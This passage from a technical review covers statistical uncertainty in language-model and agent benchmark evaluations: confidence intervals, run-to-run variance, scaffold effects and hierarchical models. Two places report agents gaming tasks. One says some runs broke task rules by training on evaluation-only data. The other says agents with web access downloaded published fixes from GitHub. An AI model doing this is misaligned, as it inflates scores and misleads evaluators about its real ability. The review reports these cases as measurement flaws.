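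Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 items right. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or 5.5 points, and a 95% interval from 79% to 101%. If the model gets all 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean its true success rate is certain to be 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Let θ be the model's true success rate on the pool of items, with a uniform prior. The probability of 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones is proportional to θ²⁷(1 − θ)³. The prior is constant, so the posterior is proportional to the same expression. It belongs to a standard family called beta distributions:

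posterior = Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) = Beta(28, 4)

The distribution's mean is 28/32, or 87.5%, and its middle 95% runs from 74.2% to 96.4%. The lower end is 5 points below that of the normal interval, and the upper end stays below 100%. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the interval is 89% to 99.9%.

The Wilson interval, a method from 1927, gives almost the same answer without a prior. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval calculates it from each possible value of θ, and includes every θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. For 27 correct answers out of 30, it gives 74.4% to 96.5%. The table compares it with the normal interval for a score of 90%.

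| Items | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 300 | 86.6% to 93.4% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items to test how often each method's intervals contained the known true success rate. The normal intervals did badly on the smallest tests. Even at 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The Bayesian and Wilson 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size. For grouped items and paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods designed for those cases did well on small tests.

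The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because they drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from a narrower range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

They decline to name a number of items above which the normal approximation is safe. That number depends on the score, since the approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. At a score of 90% with 300 or more items, the methods differ by at most half a point, which is much smaller than the interval. The choice of method therefore matters for a 30-problem mathematics competition but hardly at all for MMLU.

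### Item noise and run noise across many models

Miller gave formulas but few measurements of how large the two parts of the variance are in practice. Wang measured both parts by comparing the results of more than 100,000 pairs of models on individual items across many benchmarks.

When two models answered the same items once each, the variance of the difference was usually close to p(1 − p) per item, where p is one model's score. The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as that of a single score. If two equally good models answered separate items, it would be 1.4 times as large. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' answers to the same items, the value Miller had assumed for illustration. A reader who has only two published totals can use this rule to judge roughly whether the gap is significant.

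Wang explains the pattern with a simple theory, which assumes that success probabilities on the items follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so a model gets most items either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For one model, half of the variance then comes from differences between items and half from the luck of each attempt. If a second model has the same success probability on every item, the item differences cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the variance from the two models' luck, which adds up to exactly p(1 − p).

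Real models are similar enough for this to be roughly true. On MATH500, the item part of the standard error of a difference was typically less than half the run part. On SWE-bench Verified, for models trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth. Averaging several runs therefore improves paired comparisons a great deal, as Wang's figures for HumanEval show for models that score about 50%:

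| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues found that repeated runs helped little on their programming problems, but they were estimating one model's score on new problems, so differences in difficulty did not cancel. They also used a low temperature, while Wang's result holds best at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

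On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, however, score differences between models near the level of guessing are noisier than the theory predicts. Wang also left out corrections for grouped items, so the estimated noise from items is probably too small for benchmarks that draw many items from one source.

### Does sampling error apply to a fixed test?

Some researchers conclude that sampling error is irrelevant when every model takes the same published test, because no new questions are drawn. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) defends this view for cases where the benchmark itself is of interest, such as reporting performance on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so a model that always solves half of them and never solves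 the rest would score 50% every time. Miller's formula would still give that score a nonzero margin of error.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), guidance on using language models to select studies for literature reviews, takes a similar position. It allows researchers to omit confidence intervals when they report full results on a single dataset, and asks them to say which population any interval refers to. Another argument for this position is that benchmark authors write or select items for particular reasons, so the items are not a random sample and the super-population is imaginary.

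Wang and Miller reply that hardly anyone cares about the particular items. Wang accepts two exceptions: tests whose published questions people are supposed to learn, such as a driving theory test, and problems that matter in themselves, such as famous open questions in mathematics. Otherwise the items stand for a broader ability. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and would each repeat their answers on every run. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but if the two models' successes are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, and another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing confidence intervals that include only run-to-run variance.

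Both sides are using correct formulas, but for different claims. "Model A scores higher than model B on GPQA-Diamond" is about a fixed test, so only run-to-run variance matters. "Model A is better than model B at graduate-level science" also covers questions that aren't on the test, so sampling error applies even though both models took the same test. NIST points out that a difference between two models can be significant for the first kind of claim but not the second. In the 500-item example, if each model gave the same answers on every run, A's 5-point lead on the test would be exact, but the interval for the wider claim would still be 1.2 to 8.8 points.

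The narrower interval is still too narrow for claims about other items, even though the test's items are not random draws. If the benchmark's authors chose unusual items, the score is a worse guide to other items than the formula suggests, so the true uncertainty is larger. An interval designed for one claim also works poorly for the other. Ye constructed fixed-test intervals for a measure close to the share of problems a model can ever solve. After Ye widened them to cover new problems, they were about twice as wide as intervals designed for new problems.

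A trend in AI capability is meant to describe ability beyond the questions on a particular test, so its error bars should include sampling error. But models that took the same test answered the same questions. If those questions happened to be easy, they raised all the models' scores and had little effect on the slope. Treating the errors in the scores as independent therefore overstates the noise in the differences between models. In the 500-item example, the standard error of the difference between two models would be 3.0 points instead of 1.9.

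## Agents, scaffolds and test machines (from 2025)

An AI agent, which is a language model working through a scaffold, may need more than a hundred steps to finish one task, whereas a multiple-choice question takes one reply. The agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Each step is another chance for two runs of the same task to diverge. A different early choice changes what the model reads afterwards, a tool or network connection may fail, and the agent may run out of time or memory before it finishes.

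### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran three open models with two scaffolds at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. One scaffold, nano-agent, was their own minimal program. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, was trained with it. The table shows the average score and standard deviation across the ten runs.

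| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

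The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not make scores more repeatable. The paper's abstract gives standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting, but this is true of only three of the six combinations. The other three had standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.5. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

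Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from single runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point gain on these 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

They also found that two runs on the same task typically first differ within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two Qwen3 runs on a bug in the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens. The first run then continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched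 the whole folder and solved the task.

Most early differences don't change the outcome, but agents seem less consistent than models that write one answer. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would pass at least once and fail at least once on about 37% of tasks, and Devstral 2 with nano-agent on about 27%. Zhou and colleagues found a figure of about 20% on short programming problems, but they used different models and a low temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary even more on longer tasks, but did not test this.

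### One task, 52 times

A score over 500 tasks hides most of the variation on each task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran agents 584 times on a single task. The agent receives working code that trains a small model to predict whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has 40 experiments to improve it. The resulting model is scored on a million flights the agent has not seen, using AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting code scores 0.7148.

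The main experiment tested three agents with two models each, running each of the six pairings 52 times with identical settings. The average scores of the pairings spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing, 0.0107. If an evaluator compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Distinguishing agents this close would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

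Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 made a clearer difference. It raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, with about 150 runs of each model. If each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

Almost none of this variation came from the scoring, since retraining the same finished code reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven best results.

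These figures come from one task, so the numbers of runs don't apply to a whole benchmark. If 500 tasks each varied this much, independently of one another, the standard deviation of their average would be about 22 times smaller than for one task.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed reporting an agent's consistency as an intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine:

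ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

The ICC is 1 if the agent gets the same result on an item every time, and 0 if every item has the same chance of success. For the invented benchmark of 200 items, the ICC is 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.38.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's questions need reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. The last column below, calculated from their variances, shows how much a score would vary between single runs.

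| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 3.8 points |
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 3.2 points |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 points |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 6.0 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 points |

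They treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. That advice is too strict. On GAIA level 3, GPT-4o had a much lower ICC than GPT-5, but its score varied less. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it, which lowered its ICC. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lower ICC, yet after 64 runs its 14-point lead on those 50 questions was about 20 standard errors.

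The ICC is more useful for planning. If the groups are agents instead of items, it shows how well a single run separates the agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an ICC of 39.4% of this kind, pooled over three tasks. The Spearman–Brown formula from educational testing then gives the reliability of an average over R runs:

reliability = R × ICC / (1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 39.4%, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes seven runs.

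Neither an ICC nor a standard deviation shows which tasks are unstable. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 tests (16 scenarios, each with two simulated users). The agent's overall quality index was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the automatic checks of its work passed in all five runs on only 15 tests and failed in all five on one. The result changed between runs on the other 16.

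The index looked steady partly because it averages six measures, and the checks are only one of them. The results imply that the pass rate on the checks alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points per run. Half of the tests were unstable, but two-thirds of the variance comes from the nine that passed two or three times out of five, which are a little over a quarter of all the tests.

### Test machines and model providers

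Agents work on machines with limits on memory, processing power and time. If the limits are tight, the machine may stop a program the agent started, or time may run out while the agent is pursuing a correct approach. Such failures can depend on how busy the machine is, which adds run-to-run variance. Tight limits also systematically disadvantage slow or wordy models. Terminal-Bench reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time and output limits in its leaderboard run, in which it used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

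Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the limits in version 4.0 by following a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Generous resource limits can also change what a benchmark measures. On a machine with little memory, an agent has to use memory efficiently, while on one with plenty it can install large software packages or try many solutions by brute force. If two developers use different machines, their scores may therefore reflect somewhat different abilities, even if neither machine ever fails.

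Internet access can also affect scores. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents could use the web, and in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

Test environments can also change after release, when the outside software they depend on is updated. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 for this and other defects and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.958).

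The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers. Some providers returned errors or empty replies, and some cut answers off before they reached the advertised length limit. Providers generally served GLM-4.6, a newer model, less well than established ones such as Qwen3. This would make the latest scores in a trend too low until the providers fixed their software, so a steady rise could look like a slowdown.

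### How much does the scaffold matter?

Some comparisons suggest that the scaffold matters enormously. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral 2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap of about 20 run-to-run standard deviations. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

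Many scaffold comparisons use only one run per scaffold, so part of the gap in scores may be chance. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found differences of 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, but on only 50 tasks.

Liu and Han addressed this by also rerunning agents unchanged. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode (which is open source), and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Changing the model changed 26%.

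Four of the models also took most of the remaining tasks. Where an entry has two scores, they come from repeated runs.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

No scaffold was best for every model. For eight of the twelve pairs of scores, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. The DeepSeek results show that a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

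Some combinations of model and scaffold showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8 27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably because the model's replies sometimes reached the length limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't, and it failed 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Some of that gap may be luck, because it was the most extreme of many comparisons and was under 2 points on the larger set.

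*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models, each run with three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance in individual outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half of all attempts succeed, the small shares for model and scaffold still correspond to standard deviations of about 8 points between models and almost 3 points between scaffolds. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

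The scaffold matters most when the model is short of a resource the scaffold manages. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context of about 20,000 tokens, which a long task soon fills. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the unmodified scaffold and 72 with a version that shortened old tool outputs and responded when the agent got stuck. For current models with ample context, switching between well-made scaffolds usually changes the score by a few points, unless there is a specific fault such as a cut-off reply.

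### A common scaffold or the best one?

An evaluator can test every model with the same scaffold or give each model the one that suits it best. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center's dashboard uses one simple command-line scaffold for all models to make the comparison fair. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable systems can do.

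A common scaffold may suit some models better than others, as OpenCode's handling of long replies shows, and the models it suits less are at a disadvantage on every run. Choosing the best scaffold for each model removes that disadvantage, but the result then depends on how hard the evaluator searched. If the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy scores, that score will also be too high on average, as it is with prompts.

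Whether the match between a model and a scaffold counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. A good match is a real advantage to a company choosing a coding product, but it distorts the results for a researcher ranking the models themselves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 22 agent benchmarks, defined as the share of the variance in measured standing that reflects real differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. The figures for models are uncertain because most of the benchmarks the paper describes in detail had been run with only two or three scaffolds.

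The choice of scaffold also determines what a trend means. With a fixed scaffold, the slope shows how models improve when they use that scaffold. With the best scaffold available at each date, it also includes progress in scaffolds. Either can be useful, but a series should not mix them. When Epoch AI upgraded its *SWE-bench Verified* scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It handled the change by retesting key models and leaving the older results out of its default chart.

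Terminal-Bench numbers its versions to make such breaks visible. A change in the first number means models have to be rerun, while a change in the second means stored results only need to be rescored. Old results remain valid if only the third number changes.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Mustahsan and colleagues point out that when the total number of attempts is fixed, within-item variance adds the same amount of error however the attempts are divided, so it is better to add tasks than to repeat them. In their example, the between-item variance is five times the within-item variance and the evaluator can run 400 attempts. Trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each. Trying 400 tasks once each would reduce it by a further 47%.

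This assumes that more tasks are available at no extra cost. If new tasks are expensive to write, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the best balance between adding tasks and repeating runs. Once an evaluator has used every task in a benchmark, only repeated runs can reduce the error further. Repeated runs also matter most for a claim about that benchmark alone.

For such a claim, the evaluator can concentrate the extra runs on unstable tasks. In the AgentLens example, if the results of the 16 consistent tests never change, running only the other 16 would give each of those twice as many extra runs for the same number of attempts, halving the variance of the average over the new runs. But a test that passed five times out of five may still fail occasionally, so the consistent tests need some repeats too.

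Comparisons between scaffolds also need many tasks. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison using 45 tasks, each run once per scaffold, would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one using 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

If the aim is to rank models regardless of scaffold, part of the budget should go to testing more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' formula shows why:

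reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + E/(nk))

Here n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models, T measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, S how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variance. Suppose M and T are 1, S is 0.5 and E is 3.3, and each model gets 50 attempts. Using one scaffold on 50 tasks gives a reliability of 0.63, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using two scaffolds on the same 25 tasks gives 0.74.

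In Hardy and colleagues' data, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. Adding scaffolds would help less where S is small, as Liu and Han's results suggest it often is for current coding products. Hardy and colleagues project a larger gain from adding benchmarks when ranking models across varied kinds of agent work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

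## Hierarchical models of a single evaluation (from 2025)

The reliability formula for agent benchmarks takes the variances between models, tasks and scaffolds as inputs. Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances with a hierarchical model, which has a parameter for every AI model, item, prompt and scaffold. It assumes that the parameters of each kind come from a shared distribution, and it estimates the parameters and the spread of each distribution together from the same data.

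### The model line by line

Suppose model m attempts item i with prompt p and scaffold s. The result is a Bernoulli draw, which works like a coin toss that comes up "pass" with probability P. The effects add up in log-odds, another name for the logit scale, so that no combination of effects can push P below 0 or above 1:

log-odds of a pass = θₘ − bᵢ + uₘᵢ + vₘₚ + wₘₛ

- θₘ is the model's latent capability.
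- bᵢ is the item's difficulty.
- uₘᵢ is how much better this model does on this item than its capability and the item's difficulty would suggest, perhaps because it saw something similar in training.
- vₘₚ is the effect of the prompt on this model.
- wₘₛ is the effect of the scaffold on this model.

If these are 1.0, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the log-odds are 0.6 and the model passes 65% of the time. An analyst can add terms for prompt or scaffold effects that all models share, or multiply P by a ceiling to allow for wrong answer keys.

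The model has no separate term for run-to-run variance because each run is a new Bernoulli draw with the same P, and these draws already produce that variance. Equivalently, the model adds random noise with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, to the log-odds and counts a pass whenever the total is above zero. The remaining variance of 3.3 in the earlier scaffold example is the variance of this noise.

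The following pseudocode gives the whole model. With small changes in syntax, it will run in Stan, PyMC or NumPyro, three widely used statistics programs.

Each row of the data records one attempt, with y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail. The variables m, i, p and s are the row's model, item, prompt and scaffold.

mu        ~ Normal(0, 1.5)     # average capability, in log-odds
sd_model  ~ HalfNormal(1.0)    # spread of each group of effects
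sd_item   ~ HalfNormal(1.5)
sd_mi     ~ HalfNormal(1.0)
sd_prompt ~ HalfNormal(0.3)
sd_scaf   ~ HalfNormal(0.5)

# Every z below is a separate Normal(0, 1) draw.
theta[m] = mu + sd_model * z_model[m]
b[i]     = sd_item   * z_item[i]
u[m,i]   = sd_mi     * z_mi[m,i]
v[m,p]   = sd_prompt * z_prompt[m,p]
w[m,s]   = sd_scaf   * z_scaf[m,s]

y ~ Bernoulli(inverse_logit(theta[m] - b[i] + u[m,i] + v[m,p] + w[m,s]))
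```

A half-normal distribution is a bell curve cut off at zero, so it suits a spread, which cannot be negative. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models carry grammatical rules from one language to another, uses the same kind of prior, with a scale of 1.0 for items and 0.5 for separately trained copies of a model. Multiplying a spread by a standard normal z gives the same distribution as drawing the effect directly, but the software can often explore this form more easily.

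The software returns several thousand samples from the posterior, each a complete set of parameter values. The analyst estimates benchmark accuracy by averaging P over the fitted items in each sample. For generalized accuracy, the analyst instead draws new values of b and u from their estimated distributions, which adds sampling error.

### Partial pooling

The shared distributions produce partial pooling, and the mathematics is simplest when everything is normal. Suppose a model's true score is T and its measured score x has standard error s. Comparable models have true scores with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The posterior density of T is then proportional to:

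exp(−(x − T)² / 2s²) × exp(−(T − μ)² / 2τ²)

This is highest where the pull of the data equals the pull of the group, (x − T) / s² = (T − μ) / τ². Solving for T gives:

pooled estimate = μ + k(x − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The posterior variance is k × s². The weight k is close to 1 when the test is long and close to 0 when the test is short and the group is tightly clustered.

Suppose comparable models average 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Model A has answered 500 items and model B only 30.

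| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 350 of 500 | 22 of 30 |
| Raw score | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 8.1 points |
| Weight k on its own score | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pooled estimate | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| 95% credible interval | 65% to 73% | 55% to 74% |

Pooling reverses the order. On the raw scores alone, B has about a 66% chance of being the better model. With pooling, that chance falls to 21%, because 22 correct answers out of 30 could easily be luck and few comparable models score above 70%.

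τ can also be estimated from the data. If the measured scores of the comparable models have a standard deviation of 7.2 points and a typical standard error of 4, the true scores have a standard deviation τ of about √(7.2² − 4²), or about 6 points. A full hierarchical model estimates τ jointly with the other parameters, and its intervals account for the uncertainty in τ.

The choice of group matters. If B is a year newer than the rest, pulling its estimate toward their average will make the estimate too low. A trend model avoids this by replacing the constant μ with the trend line's value at each release date.

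### Which repetitions identify which variance

A hierarchical model can separate two effects only if the evaluator varied one while holding the other fixed. If each model gets only one prompt, the model effect θₘ and the prompt effect vₘₚ appear together in every row for model m. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 leaves every predicted probability the same, so the data determine only their sum. The software will still print an estimate of the prompt spread, but that estimate will only reflect the prior.

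| What the evaluator repeats | What this separates |
|---|---|
| Several models on the same items | Item difficulty from quirks of one model |
| Several runs with everything else fixed | Model-by-item effects from run-to-run variance |
| Several prompts per model | Prompt effects from capability |
| Several scaffolds per model | Scaffold effects from capability |

Extra runs cannot replace extra prompts. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, a prompt's effect on a given model is consistent across runs, so averaging over runs doesn't remove it. However, an evaluator only needs to test a few models with several prompts to estimate how much scores vary across prompts, if it is reasonable to assume that the other models' scores vary by a similar amount.

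Repeated runs can distinguish models that look the same after one run. In the invented benchmark of 200 items, the model's success probability is 0.9 on some items and 0.3 on others. Another model might succeed with probability 0.6 on every item. After one run, both have passed about 60% of the items, and their own results don't distinguish them. After two runs, the first model has passed about 45% of the items both times, and the second about 36%. Other models' answers show which items are hard in general, but not which ones are unusually hard for one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason, noting that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

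Some analysts skip the hierarchical model and calculate the variances directly from the average score for each combination of item and prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns that this treats noisy averages as exact, the same problem that PromptEval avoids. According to the paper, the direct method is reasonably stable only when most combinations have at least 20 to 30 responses. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because ordinary regression and analysis of variance do not shrink estimates based on very few observations.

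Real leaderboards lack results for many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The main dataset that Hardy and colleagues used for their agent study contains 29,923 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, but each benchmark has results for only two or three of those scaffolds. One scaffold appears on eight of the nine benchmarks, which lets the analysis compare results across benchmarks. If two sets of models had no test or scaffold in common, the analysis would still produce a comparison between them, but it would come from the priors and have no support in the data.

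Estimates of spread are also imprecise when there are few groups. With three scaffolds, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With twelve, it runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. Hardy and colleagues' results show this imprecision in estimates of how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

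### Generalizability analysis

Generalizability theory, the source of the earlier split between common and specific prompt effects, uses these models in two stages. A G-study estimates the variance from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. Messing used this approach to compare ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the estimated accuracy, so the D-study allocation used extra calls for new items first, then for new prompts once all 200 items were in use. Running each item three times with one prompt instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

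A D-study can also show when adding more measurements is no longer worthwhile. In Messing's safety evaluation, where language models judged the answers, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Two tests with the same average score can have different variance components. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard both averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On a test of logical fallacies, the questions differed less in difficulty, and models' answers to the same question varied more. Repeated runs would therefore reduce noise more on the fallacies test.

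*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that "pure repeat effects", meaning shifts that affect a whole run, account for only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance. Chance differences on individual items mostly end up in the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the variance, so the small repeat effect does not mean that rerunning a model hardly matters.

The largest decomposition of score variance covers the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and attributed the variance in scores to the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the model's architecture, and its deployment type, such as whether it was tuned for chat.

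| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mainly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect comparisons between models tested on the same ones. The contributor share reflects real differences between models, because contributors use different training data and methods. In a trend, it would be process scatter rather than measurement noise. Error bars still need to account for it, because many of the submissions are variants of a few base models, and treating them as thousands of independent models makes any fitted relationship look too precise.

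*AI Cartography* also measures how well one slope describes the relationship between score and model size. Its measure of reliability is the squared average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes across groups. For raw scores this is 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes is almost as large as their average. For a general ability inferred from the answers to individual items, it is 0.97. The two figures measure variation across different groups, and the paper says they are not directly exchangeable, so the gap between them does not show how much noise the model removed.

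### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, brought this kind of model to everyday AI evaluation. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their framework offers two main classes of model. A binomial model treats the number of passes in a group of attempts as the sum of Bernoulli draws with the same probability. A beta-binomial model gives each task its own success probability q:

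q ~ Beta(Pφ, (1 − P)φ)

Here P is the average q predicted from capability and difficulty, and φ controls how similar the tasks are. When φ is large, every q is close to P, and when φ is small, the model passes most tasks nearly always or nearly never. Among tasks with the same P, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks is 1 / (1 + φ). Wang's theory for pairs of models corresponds to φ = 1, which makes that share one half.

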